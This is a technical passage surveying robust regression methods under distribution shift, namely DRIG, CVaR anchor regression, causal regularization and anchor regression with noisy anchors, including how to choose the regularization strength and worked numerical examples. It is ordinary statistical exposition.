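The main test of DRIG uses gene activity in human retinal cells and predicts one of the ten most active genes from the other nine. The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells plus ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, in each of which the experimenters had disturbed one of the ten genes. The test environments were selected from hundreds of others, in which genes outside the ten had been disturbed, by taking the 50 where OLS trained on the undisturbed cells did worst. On these 50, DRIG's largest error fell as γ rose and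 levelled off at around γ = 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with a higher largest error, and group DRO did worse than both. Because the test environments were selected for OLS's poor performance, the comparison with OLS favours any method that differs from it. The comparison with anchor regression and group DRO is less affected.

In a second test, Shen and colleagues predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients from 31 variables. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than OLS on the pooled data, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. None of the four regions met the condition for a reference environment, so the theorem does not explain the result. Also, 67 patients from one hospital are little evidence about hospitals in general.

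### CVaR anchor regression: covering rare shifts

Londschien's variant keeps anchor regression's data requirements and its separation of mean from variance. It needs no reference environment, and it suits data with many environments of which only a few have large shifts. The objective is

Σ_e w_e σ_e²(b) + γ·CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²).

*Conditional value at risk*, CVaR_α, is the average over the worst share α. With 20 hospitals of equal size and α = 0.1, it is the average of the two largest squared mean residuals. Formally, it is the maximum of Σ_e q_e μ_e(b)² over weights q_e that sum to 1 and satisfy 0 ≤ q_e ≤ w_e/α. At α = 1 the only possible weights are the original shares, so the method is ordinary anchor regression.

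The theorem has the same form as before. For every b, the objective equals the worst-case risk over the set

C(α, γ) = ⋃_q {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ Σ_e q_e δ_e δ_eᵀ},

where the union runs over all permitted weights. Each choice of weights gives one ellipsoid, to which the argument for anchor regression applies, and the maximum over weights corresponds to the union of the ellipsoids. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the weights can be anything, and the union is

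√γ · conv{±δ_e},

the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. At γ = 1 it contains every training shift, including the rarest. For any α, the set lies inside the anchor regression ellipsoid with strength γ/α, so it contains no new directions.

Londschien's first example has two predictors, two hidden confounders and no causal effect of X on Y:

X = δ_e + H + ε_X, Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y.

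Common environments supply 90% of the data and have shifts of ±(1, 0), while rare ones supply the other 10% and have shifts of ±(0, 3). The outcome noise ε_Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones, and every other noise term has variance 1. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 in the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle of radius √(0.9γ). The circle reaches the rare shifts only when γ is at least 10, and it then also covers shifts in the first direction three times as long as any in training. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the set is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3), which just covers all the training shifts.

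The coefficients and risks follow directly from the equations:

| Method | Coefficients | Common environments | Rare environments | Rare shift doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 | 6.38 |
| Group DRO | (0.34, 0.35) | 3.21 | 3.21 | 6.57 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 | 2.97 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 | 2.96 |
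| Causal coefficients | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

CVaR anchor regression does better than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment, because it shrinks mainly the coefficient that the rare shift affects. Group DRO has, by construction, the smallest maximum risk over the training environments, but its coefficients are almost those of OLS. The rare shift adds 1.12 to its risk, while the common shift adds only 0.12. The extra noise in the common environments hides this difference until the rare shift doubles. If the noise were the same everywhere, CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and a small enough α would give the same coefficients as group DRO.

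DRIG's fixed weights make it less sensitive to this kind of noise. As long as no predictor depends on the outcome, extra outcome noise adds a constant to DRIG's objective and leaves the coefficients unchanged. Extra noise in a predictor changes them, because DRIG treats it as a disturbance that may grow further. CVaR anchor regression averages such noise over the environments and does not protect against an increase, so DRIG is the better choice if measurements at future hospitals may be noisier.

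Londschien also tested the method by predicting the logarithm of the amount paid for New York taxi trips from their distance, duration, time and other details. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the average over all zones stayed about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model. Londschien matched the models by their average error in April, which was unknown in July, so the result shows that better combinations of α and γ existed, but not that an analyst could have found them in advance.

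A small α does not help if the shifts follow a Gaussian or another elliptical distribution. Given unlimited data, CVaR anchor regression then has the same coefficients as anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates are noisier. In an example with one predictor and Gaussian shifts, Londschien derives the variance of the estimated coefficient, multiplied by the sample size. At γ = 1, this scaled variance is 0.56 for α = 1 and 0.87 for α = 0.1. Most of the increase comes from the stronger penalty, since ordinary anchor regression with the equivalent γ of 4.4 has a scaled variance of 0.86. At α = 0.01, with γ lowered to keep the penalty equally strong, the scaled variance is 0.95.

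Another problem is that, because of sampling noise, the worst share may consist of hospitals with few patients and no real shift. In Londschien's simulations of three examples with non-elliptical shifts or a nonlinear outcome, a smaller α lowered the typical test error once there were about 1,000 observations. With fewer, it could raise the error in one of the three.

### Causal regularization: two environments and no causal model

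Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, do without the causal model. They need two environments with finite second moments, and neither has to be a reference. Let Q_e be the second-moment matrix of the predictors and the outcome together. For a linear predictor, the risk depends on the distribution only through this matrix:

R_e(b) = (b, −1) Q_e (b, −1)ᵀ.

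Let G be the difference between the two environments' second-moment matrices for the predictors alone, and let b* be a coefficient vector at which the difference in risk, R₁(b) − R₂(b), has zero gradient. The method minimizes

½(R₁(b) + R₂(b)) + (γ/2)·D(b), with D(b) = (b − b*)ᵀ|G|(b − b*).

Here |G| is G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. If doses vary more at one hospital and blood pressure varies more at the other, G has eigenvalues of both signs, and taking absolute values makes both differences count as shifts. At γ = 0 the method is OLS with the two environments weighted equally, and as γ grows its estimate approaches b*.

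The class of protected distributions contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix Q satisfies

Q ⪯ ½(Q₁ + Q₂) + (γ/2)·Q_D,

where Q_D is the matrix for which D(b) = (b, −1) Q_D (b, −1)ᵀ. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk over this class equals the objective for every b. The upper bound follows from multiplying both sides of the inequality by (b, −1), and a Gaussian distribution with the largest permitted matrix attains it.

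When one environment has larger second moments than the other in every direction, causal regularization gives the same coefficients as DRIG with equal weights and a strength of γ + 1. The two methods differ when neither environment dominates. In one simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, there are two predictors and each environment shifts a different one. Causal regularization approaches the causal coefficients (1, 0) as γ grows. Anchor regression does not, because requiring equal average residuals in the two environments places only one condition on the two coefficients.

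Removing the causal model does not remove all restrictions on the future. D(b*) is zero, so every distribution in the class must satisfy

R(b*) ≤ ½(R₁(b*) + R₂(b*)).

For a new environment to be in the class, the limiting coefficients b* must predict at least as well there as they did on average in training, whatever the value of γ. A hospital can therefore be outside the class just because its outcomes have become harder to predict. A training environment can be outside it too. If b* has different risks in the two training environments, the one with the higher risk is above the average and so is outside the class at every γ.

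Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on the same retinal cells and the same number of genes as Shen and colleagues. One training environment was the 11,485 undisturbed cells, and the other pooled 1,120 cells with disturbances to four of the nine predictor genes. They compared the method with OLS in the 417 remaining environments. OLS had the lower error in 75.3% of them with the full training data, but in only 22.8% with 100 cells from each training environment.

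In most environments the differences were small, and the larger ones tended to favour causal regularization. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' more favourable results, since they tested only on the 50 hardest environments. A worst-case method can do slightly worse in most environments and still reduce the largest errors. The reversal with 100 cells probably has a different explanation, because the guarantee assumes unlimited data and Berarducci and colleagues attribute the improvement in the small sample to OLS's greater sampling error.

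In their second test, they checked whether the method identifies causes. They used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with lamps, polarizers and sensors whose causal structure is known. The outcome was the infrared reading at one sensor, which has five direct causes among the 17 predictors. They fitted the method and OLS to each pair of the 53 environments and tested which predictors mattered. In the 857 pairs where cross-validation chose a positive γ, the share of non-causes correctly left out rose from 0.641 with OLS to 0.681, or about half a false cause fewer per fit, while the share of causes found fell from 0.647 to 0.637. The reported p-value for the first difference is about 10⁻¹², but it was calculated as if the pairs were independent, when they reuse the same 53 environments.

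### Whether a future distribution belongs to the set

Nobody can confirm, before the data arrive, that a future distribution belongs to any of these sets. For causal regularization, the worst-case identity follows from algebra and holds for any two data sets with finite second moments, so it doesn't show which distributions will occur. With the causal model behind DRIG and anchor regression, an analyst can judge how far the disturbances can grow if the mechanisms stay the same, which is a more specific question. A clinician, for example, may have a view on whether dosing policies elsewhere vary twice as much as in the training hospitals. But the assumption that the mechanisms stay the same is just as hard to verify in advance.

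If a new hospital has recorded predictors but no outcomes for its first patients, an analyst can partly check whether it is in the protected set by comparing the predictors' second-moment matrix with the corresponding part of the bound for DRIG or causal regularization. Apart from sampling error, a violation proves that the hospital is outside the set. A hospital that satisfies this part of the bound may still be outside, because two hospitals can have the same distribution of predictors but a different relation between predictors and outcome. A full check needs outcomes from the new hospital, and with enough of those the analyst could refit the model.

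Berarducci and colleagues made an approximate check of this kind after the fact. With the full training data, they classified 121 of the 417 test environments as inside the class at γ = 0 and another 77 at the chosen γ of 1.93. The guarantee therefore did not apply to the other 219, more than half. In the small-sample analysis, causal regularization did much better than OLS in several environments outside its class, but the theorem gave no reason to expect this.

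A guarantee of this type is still useful for comparing models, because it specifies which changes a model can withstand and how much the protection worsens its predictions when those changes do not occur. It does not indicate how likely the changes are.

All of these sets come from differences between training environments. DRIG uses S_e − S_0, CVaR anchor regression uses the individual shifts δ_e, causal regularization uses the difference between two second-moment matrices, and group DRO uses mixtures of the training distributions. In a direction where the training environments do not differ, γ multiplies zero in the first three methods, and group DRO mixes identical distributions. If every training hospital measured blood pressure with the same type of device, the data give none of these methods a way to protect against a change of device at a new hospital.

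## Choosing the strength parameter without knowing future shifts

Anchor regression's robustness set has a shape determined by the training environments and a size determined by γ. In a direction seen in training, √γ is the length of the longest shift covered, divided by the root-mean-square length of the training shifts. The training data give only the root-mean-square length. Suppose two analysts have identical records from the same hospitals. One will use the model at a hospital whose shift has the root-mean-square length, and so needs γ = 1. The other will use it at a hospital whose shift is ten times as long, and so needs γ = 100. Any calculation on the records alone would give both analysts the same γ.

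Standard tuning methods do not solve the problem of choosing γ for unknown future shifts. The minimum of the anchor regression objective rises with γ, because a larger robustness set contains worse cases. In the toy example, where X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, the minimum is 1 + 4(1 + γ)/(2 + γ), so choosing γ to minimize it always gives 0. Ordinary cross-validation splits patients at random, so the held-out patients come from the same mix of hospitals as the rest. With enough data, it therefore selects OLS, which has the lowest error on that mix. In *Rejoinder*, Bühlmann (2020) wrote that there was no fully satisfactory proposal yet for choosing γ.

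### The cost of a wrong value

In the toy example, the risk of b(γ) under a shift of size t in the predictor is

1 + 4·[(1 + γ)² + 1 + t²]/(2 + γ)².

The best choice is γ = t². Any other value adds

4(t² − γ)²/[(2 + γ)²(2 + t²)]

to the risk. The table lists the total risk for four choices of γ, each of which is best for one of the four shifts.

| Chosen γ | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
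| 1 (OLS) | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 | 47.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 15.00 |
| 25 | 4.72 | 4.74 | 4.85 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.96 |

Setting γ too high does much less harm here than setting it too low. Too high a γ adds less than 2 to the risk, however large γ is, but any fixed γ becomes too low as the shift grows, and the added risk then increases without limit.

An analyst who can assign probabilities to future shifts needs only the average of t² to choose γ, because the risk is linear in t². If nine hospitals in ten will have a shift of 1 and the tenth a shift of 10, the average of t² is 10.9, and the tenth hospital contributes 10 of that. Setting γ = 10.9 gives the lowest average risk, 4.69, compared with 8.07 for OLS and 5 for the causal coefficient.

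These numbers are a reason to choose γ too high rather than too low, but they leave out two drawbacks of a high γ. The first is that it increases sampling error. In Londschien's example with one predictor and Gaussian shifts, the scaled variance of the estimated coefficient rises from 0.56 at γ = 1 to 0.92 at γ = 5 and 2 in the IV limit. The increase can be far greater with a weaker anchor, and Bühlmann notes that the IV estimate can have infinite variance even when the instruments are valid.

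A large γ can also increase risk when the next shift has a different direction from the training shifts. In the earlier variant of the example where the training hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, a new prescribing policy that shifts X by t adds 1.8t² to the risk of OLS and 4t² to the risk of the limiting coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against simply taking γ to infinity because both the direction and the strength of shifts usually change somewhat between training and test data.

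### Knowledge of the largest plausible shift

The most direct rule is to set γ according to how large future shifts could be. Suppose the average doses at the training hospitals differ from the overall average by 0.1 units (root mean square), and clinicians consider 0.3 the largest difference that any hospital's policy would produce. Then γ = (0.3/0.1)² = 9. If the hospitals differ in several directions, the same γ applies to every direction. It is therefore set by the direction with the largest ratio of future to training shifts, which makes the model more conservative than necessary in the others.

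Squaring the ratio magnifies uncertainty about it, so an analyst who expects shifts between two and four times the training shift has to choose between γ = 4 and γ = 16. In the toy example, the wrong choice increases the risk moderately. With γ = 16, the risk at a shift of 2 is 4.63 instead of the best possible 4.33, while with γ = 4, the risk at a shift of 4 is 5.67 instead of 4.78.

Bühlmann recommends this rule when the analyst has reason to believe that nothing else in the system causes the anchor. It is harder to apply when the anchor acts on a hidden confounder, because clinicians would have to judge how much an unrecorded part of patients' illness varies between hospitals. In their intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues found that the best γ depended on the strength of a conventional penalty on large coefficients, so γ could not be set directly from a ratio of shift sizes.

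### A quantile of the risk across anchor values

If the predictors, the outcome and the anchor are jointly Gaussian, γ also has an interpretation without any structural model. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider the *conditional risk* E[(Y − Xᵀb)² | A], the expected squared error at a given value of the anchor. They prove that its α-quantile equals

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²],

where γ is the α-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For Gaussian data, the residual r has mean P_A r at a given anchor value and the same variance at every anchor value. The conditional risk is therefore a constant plus (P_A r)². The term P_A r is a Gaussian variable with mean zero, so its square is E[(P_A r)²] times a chi-squared variable. There is one degree of freedom however many anchors there are, because P_A r is a single number.

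Minimizing the 95% quantile of the conditional risk requires γ = 3.84. The 90% quantile corresponds to γ = 2.71 and the 99% quantile to γ = 6.63. OLS, with γ = 1, minimizes the 68% quantile.

With this rule, the analyst decides how often the model may do badly instead of judging how large the shifts will be. However, the rule assumes that future anchor values come from the same distribution as the training values. A γ of 3.84 protects against anchor values that are unusual in the training population, but not against a population in which those values are common.

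The rule also depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. In the toy example, the anchor is +1 or −1, and any coefficient has the same conditional risk at both hospitals. Every quantile of that risk therefore equals the ordinary training risk, which OLS minimizes. Using γ = 3.84 instead of OLS would raise the 95% quantile from 3.67 to 3.98. Bühlmann expects the relation to hold at least qualitatively for other distributions, with higher quantiles requiring a higher γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against setting γ this way and prefer cross-validation.

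### Leaving out whole environments

For this purpose, cross-validation must hold out whole environments, so that each fit faces a hospital it has not seen. An analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values, such as γ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
2. Remove all data from one environment, fit b(γ) to the remaining environments for each value on the grid, and compute each fit's mean squared error in the environment left out.
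3. Repeat this for every environment.
4. For each γ, combine the errors into one score, which can be their average, an upper quantile or their maximum.
5. Take the γ with the lowest score and refit the model on all the data.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) describes a similar leave-one-out procedure for a related estimator. Bühlmann and Ćevid suggest using the maximum in step 4, while Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a quantile and leave out several environments at a time.

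The selected γ depends heavily on whether the score is the average or the largest error over the left-out hospitals. Suppose the toy example has a hundred hospitals of equal size, with shifts of ±0.5 at eighty and ±2 at twenty. The average squared shift is (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/100 = 1. Leaving out one hospital barely changes the fit, so the average error is close to the ordinary training risk, and minimizing it gives a γ of about 1. The largest error is the risk at t = 2, and minimizing it gives a γ of about 4.

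Averaging therefore gives a fit close to OLS when there are many environments. With k environments of equal size, the selected value is roughly k/(k − 2), or 1.25 for ten environments, because the left-out environment does not contribute to the variation used in the fit. Londschien and colleagues minimized the average error and typically obtained values between 1 and 4. These suited the data sets most like those in training but were too small for the truly different ones.

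Even the largest held-out risk can't guarantee protection against shifts larger than those in the left-out environments. In the example with a hundred hospitals, the largest held-out risk for γ = 4 is 4.33, but its risk at a new hospital with a shift of 10 would be 15. Calculating that 15 from the theorem requires assuming that the system stays linear at five times the largest shift on record, and no left-out hospital tests that assumption. Choosing γ = 100 would lower the risk at the new hospital to 4.96, but the held-out errors give no reason to prefer it, because it does worse than γ = 4 at all hundred hospitals. Bühlmann states the underlying assumption that a new environment lies within the range of those already observed.

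With few environments, the procedure can select a larger γ than this calculation suggests. Leaving out the most strongly shifted hospital reduces the average shift among the rest, so predicting well at the omitted hospital requires a higher γ. The refitted model then protects against somewhat larger shifts than any in the data, but this extra protection has not been tested either.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried quantile-based selection on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and treated each day as a separate environment. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and recorded the quantiles of the daily mean squared error.

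The best γ for the 90% quantile was about 2, which reduced that quantile by 10% compared with OLS. The Gaussian formula gives 2.71. For the 5% quantile, the best γ was about 0.35, whereas the formula gives 0.004. As γ rose, errors fell on the hardest days and rose slightly on the easiest days, as the theory predicts. The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic because γ was chosen on the same blocks used to measure the improvement. A γ of 2 is also small, covering shifts only 1.4 times the root-mean-square training shift.

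### Leaving out the most extreme environments

To simulate future shifts larger than past ones, an analyst can train on the mildly shifted environments and choose γ by the error in the strongly shifted ones. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* includes a variant of its procedure that scores each γ by its largest error across separate validation environments.

The analyst would train on the eighty hospitals with shifts of ±0.5 and validate on the twenty with shifts of ±2. The average squared shift in the training part is 0.25, so the best γ is 4/0.25 = 16. When refitting on all hundred hospitals, the analyst could keep γ at 16, which covers shifts up to 4. This assumes that future hospitals will exceed the present ones by as much as the extreme hospitals exceed the mild ones. Alternatively, the analyst could lower γ to 4, which covers shifts up to 2, the largest tested in validation,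 and assume that future shifts will be no larger. The analyst cannot tell from the data which assumption is better.

This approach also requires a way to rank the environments. A shift in dosing policy shows up in the average values of the predictors, but a shift that acts directly on the outcome may not. If the extreme hospitals are the only ones that vary in some direction, training on the remaining hospitals gives no protection in that direction at any γ, so the validation error is a poor guide to which γ to use after refitting.

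### Using a small sample from the target

Some outcomes from the new hospital make choosing γ much easier, because the analyst has to select only one number instead of re-estimating every coefficient. A small sample can rule out a γ that performs much worse than another, but it can't separate two values that perform almost equally well. Suppose the analyst compares γ = 1 with γ = 25 in the toy example, using the same patients for both. At a shift of 5, the risks are 14.33 and 4.85, and the difference in average squared error reaches twice its standard error with about six patients. At a shift of 2, the risks are 5.00 and 4.74, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,800 patients.

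The sample must represent the patients for whom the hospital will use the model. If the hospital changes its dosing policy again after the sample is taken, the selected γ may be too small. A sample that has predictors but no outcomes is less informative because it does not show whether the relation between dose and outcome has changed.

### The limit that small environments impose

Even a well-chosen γ may not have its nominal effect in a finite sample because, as explained earlier, the penalty also includes the sampling noise in each environment's mean residual. If all environments have n_e observations and the same residual variance σ², the expected value of the sample objective is

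σ²·[1 − 1/n_e + γ/n_e] + γ·(average squared true mean residual).

The noise puts additional weight on the first term. Dividing by the expression in square brackets gives the strength that the penalty has in effect:

γ_eff = γ·n_e/(n_e + γ − 1).

With ten patients per hospital, a nominal γ of 5 gives an effective strength γ_eff of about 3.6, and a nominal γ of 100 gives about 9.2. As γ grows, γ_eff approaches its cap of n_e, the number of patients per hospital. To obtain an effective strength g below n_e, an analyst must set γ = g(n_e − 1)/(n_e − g), which is 9 for g = 5 and n_e = 10. If clinicians expect shifts four times as large as those in training, the required strength is 4² = 16, which exceeds the cap of 10 regardless of how many hospitals take part.

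Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of the noise from each squared mean residual. This removes the bias, but the corrected objective is no longer convex in b, so an algorithm may stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

A similar limit applies to continuous anchors. With q anchors and n observations, the projection onto the anchors captures about q/n of the noise, so n/q takes the place of n_e. This affects how to interpret the gene-activity study's test of how well the limiting coefficients replicate across tissues. According to Bühlmann and Ćevid, the test had 65 anchors and 300 to 700 samples per tissue. It used γ = 16, which is large enough to approximate the limiting coefficients but gives less sampling variance than IV.

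The highest-ranked predictor genes overlapped more between tissues for anchor regression than for the lasso, which Bühlmann and Ćevid call some evidence of better replicability. By the formula above, a nominal strength of 16 corresponds to an effective strength of about 4 to 7 at these sample sizes. This estimate is rough because the fit also included a lasso penalty and had far more predictors than samples, but the overlap is probably better evidence about moderate values of γ than about the limit.

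### PULSE: a rule for estimating a causal coefficient

Jakobsen and Peters derive a value of γ from the data alone, but for a different purpose. PULSE, their estimator of causal coefficients, uses the smallest γ of at least 1 at which a statistical test finds no significant correlation between the anchors and the residuals. The test statistic is

T(b) = n·‖Πr‖²/‖r‖²,

where Π is the projection onto the anchors. The test rejects b if T(b) exceeds a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, usually the 95% quantile. If no coefficient vector passes the test, the procedure warns the analyst that the model may be wrong.

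The γ that PULSE selects grows with the sample size. In the toy example, if the sample moments matched the true ones exactly, it would be about 3.2 with 100 observations, 13 with 1,000 and 44 with 10,000. A larger sample allows the test to detect a weaker correlation, so a larger γ is needed to remove it. This is appropriate for estimating a causal effect, because the estimate then approaches the causal coefficient when the anchors are valid instruments and there are enough of them. But the size of the shifts at future hospitals does not depend on how many records the analyst has collected from the present ones.

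A weak anchor causes the opposite problem. If the hospitals hardly differ, the test has little power and may accept the OLS coefficients, so PULSE keeps γ at or near 1. This reduces the variance of the causal estimate, but it can be the wrong choice for prediction, because a future shift may be many times larger than the small shifts seen in training.

Jakobsen and Peters prove a prediction guarantee for k-class estimators with γ fixed in advance. They state that the guarantee does not cover values of γ computed from the data, so it does not apply to PULSE.

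## When the source of the shift is unobserved or measured with noise

The theorem behind anchor regression assumes that the analyst observes the anchor without error. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital label or a date, but less so for patients' socioeconomic status. Poorer patients may come to hospital later and receive different treatment, and their share varies between regions and years. Hospitals rarely record income or wealth, but they do record postcodes, which an analyst can use to look up a deprivation score for each patient's neighbourhood. The score is a *noisy anchor measurement*, an observed variable that measures an unobserved anchor with error.

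In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) studied anchor regression with noisy measurements in place of the source of the shift. With one such measurement, anchor regression still has a worst-case guarantee, but over a smaller robustness set than if the source were observed, and the training data do not identify how much smaller. Two suitable measurements are enough to recover the larger set.

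### One noisy measurement

Suppose the measurement W is a linear function of the anchor A plus an error that has mean zero and is independent of the anchor and of all noise in the system. The analyst runs anchor regression with W in place of A and γ above 1. For the residual r, the objective can be written as

E[r²] + (γ − 1)·E[(P_W r)²],

where P_W r is the best linear prediction of r from W. From the proof of the main theorem, r = wᵀε + wᵀMA, so the first term is E[(wᵀε)²] + wᵀM E[AAᵀ] Mᵀw.

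The measurement error has no relation to r, so W and r are correlated only through the anchor. Therefore E[rWᵀ] = wᵀM E[AWᵀ], and

E[(P_W r)²] = E[rWᵀ] E[WWᵀ]⁻¹ E[Wr] = wᵀM Ω_W Mᵀw,

with Ω_W = E[AWᵀ] E[WWᵀ]⁻¹ E[WAᵀ]. Adding the terms shows that the objective is the worst-case risk over all shifts v with

vvᵀ ⪯ M(E[AAᵀ] + (γ − 1)Ω_W)Mᵀ.

Ω_W is the second-moment matrix of the part of the anchor that W predicts. It never exceeds E[AAᵀ], and equals it only if W determines the anchor. The set therefore always includes shifts of the training size, and measurement error reduces only how far the set extends beyond them. If W is unrelated to the anchor, Ω_W is zero and the method is OLS.

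With a single anchor measured with noise as W, the limit on the squared shift is 1 + (γ − 1)ρ times the anchor's mean square in training, where the *reliability ratio* ρ is the share of W's variance that comes from the anchor. In the toy example, where X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y, suppose W = A + N. The anchor A and the error N both have variance 1, so ρ is 0.5. At γ = 5, the guarantee then covers squared shifts up to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, compared with 5 if the anchor were measured without error.

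| Variance of the error | ρ | Squared shift covered at γ = 5 | Coefficient at γ = 5 | γ needed to cover 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.29 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.32 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.40 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.53 | 21 |

An analyst who overlooks the measurement error gets a less robust model and also underestimates its worst-case risk. With an error variance of 1, the minimum of the objective is 4.20, which the analyst would take as the worst-case risk for squared shifts up to 5. The model's actual risk at that limit is 4.52.

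Raising γ to 9 restores the intended protection, but choosing that value requires knowing the error variance, which can't be determined from the training data. If every variable in the example is Gaussian, including the anchor, a second system in which W is itself the anchor, measured without error, produces the same joint distribution of X, Y and W. In this second system, W has variance 2, each unit of W adds ½ to X, and ε_X has variance 1.5 instead of 1. The fit at γ = 5 is therefore 1.4 in both systems, but it protects against five times the mean squared training shift in the second and only three times in the first.

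The analyst needs outside evidence about ρ, such as a survey that compares neighbourhood scores with the actual incomes of a few hundred patients. If the survey places ρ between 0.4 and 0.8, the γ needed for fivefold protection is between 6 and 11. Choosing 11 guarantees at least fivefold protection, and gives ninefold if ρ is 0.8.

When several anchors are measured with different amounts of error, a single γ cannot correct for all of them. Suppose two independent anchors each have variance 1, and their measurements have error variances of 0.25 and 4. Covering a squared shift of 5 in the second anchor takes γ = 21, which extends coverage for the first to a squared shift of 17. Oberst and colleagues point out that such a correction gives up more ordinary accuracy than the analyst intended.

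Measurement error does not change the IV limit when there is one anchor and unlimited data. The error cancels from the ratio Cov(W, Y)/Cov(W, X), which is still 1 in the toy example. In a finite sample, a noisier measurement makes the estimate more variable.

### Two measurements

A second measurement Z, such as the patient's occupation on a numerical scale, can remove the dependence on ρ. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty term E[(P_W r)²] by

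E[rWᵀ] E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹ E[Zr].

To see why this works, write W = KA + N_W and Z = LA + N_Z, where the matrices K and L describe how the measurements respond to the anchor. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, the three factors are E[rAᵀ]Kᵀ, L E[AAᵀ]Kᵀ and L E[Ar]. When K and L are invertible they cancel, which leaves

E[rAᵀ] E[AAᵀ]⁻¹ E[Ar] = E[(P_A r)²].

The penalty computed from both measurements equals the one the analyst would have computed from the anchor itself, because the errors inflate the variance of each measurement but not the covariance between the two. The guarantee therefore again covers the full set C(γ). In the toy example, the penalty is (1 − b)²/2 from W alone and (1 − b)² from both measurements.

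The result depends on three conditions:

- Each measurement must have as many components as the anchor and respond to every direction of it, so that K and L are invertible.
- The errors of the two measurements must be uncorrelated with each other.
- Neither error may be related to the anchor or to the noise in the predictors, the outcome or the hidden confounders.

Two scores based on the same postcode would probably violate the second condition, because both are wrong for a wealthy patient in a poor neighbourhood. If the errors have a covariance of 0.5 in the toy example, the guarantee at γ = 5 covers squared shifts up to 3.67. With a covariance of −0.5, it covers squared shifts up to 9, and the model is more conservative than intended.

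Violations of the third condition are more harmful. Suppose severe illness forces some patients to move to cheaper neighbourhoods, so that W = A + H/2 + N. Then Cov(W, Y)/Cov(W, X) = 2.5/1.5 = 5/3, which is also the OLS coefficient. The fit from W alone is therefore 5/3 at every γ, and comparing the two ends of the path would wrongly suggest that the coefficient is stable. Adding a second measurement that meets all the conditions only partly fixes this, because the coefficient then approaches 4/3 instead of 1 as γ grows.

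### Targeted shifts

Anchor regression treats a shift and its mirror image alike. Sometimes the analyst knows more than that, for example that the new hospital serves a poorer region than any in training. Oberst and colleagues therefore also consider *targeted shifts*, with a robustness set centred away from the training mean. Let ν be the value of the anchor at test time, μ its expected mean and Σ a bound on its variation around μ. The set contains every ν with

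E[(ν − μ)(ν − μ)ᵀ] ⪯ Σ.

Let a(b) be the vector of slopes from a regression of the residual on the anchor. In the linear model, moving the anchor's mean to μ moves the average residual by a(b)ᵀμ, so the prediction should include that amount as an intercept. Variation around μ then adds at most a(b)ᵀΣa(b) to the risk, and the objective is

E[(r − P_A r)²] + a(b)ᵀΣa(b).

Setting μ = 0 and Σ = γE[AAᵀ] gives ordinary anchor regression, because a(b)ᵀE[AAᵀ]a(b) is E[(P_A r)²].

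Suppose the anchor at the new hospital in the toy example will have mean 3 and variance 1. Its mean square is then 10, so ordinary anchor regression needs γ = 10, which gives a coefficient of 1.17 and a risk of 4.67. The targeted fit uses the OLS coefficient of 5/3 with an intercept of −2, and its risk is 3.67, the same as OLS had in training. But the targeted fit can have a much higher risk than anchor regression if the predicted mean is wrong. If the mean is actually −3, the targeted fit's risk is 19.67, while anchor regression's is still 4.67. If the mean stays at 0, the risks are 7.67 for the targeted fit and 4.42 for anchor regression.

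In this example, noise in W halves the estimated slope in a regression on W alone, so the intercept is −1 instead of −2 and the risk rises by 1. With a second valid measurement Z, Cov(r, Z)/Cov(W, Z) gives the correct slope.

### Unobserved groups of patients

Anchor regression fixes the model before it is used at the new hospital. Other methods estimate how the unobserved variable has shifted and adapt the predictions. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) describes the *latent shift assumption* behind some of this work, which is that only the distribution of a discrete hidden confounder changes. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, handle shifts in a hidden confounder without estimating the confounder itself. Their methods need noisy measurements of the confounder, as well as either a variable that mediates the relation between predictors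 and outcome or training data from several environments.

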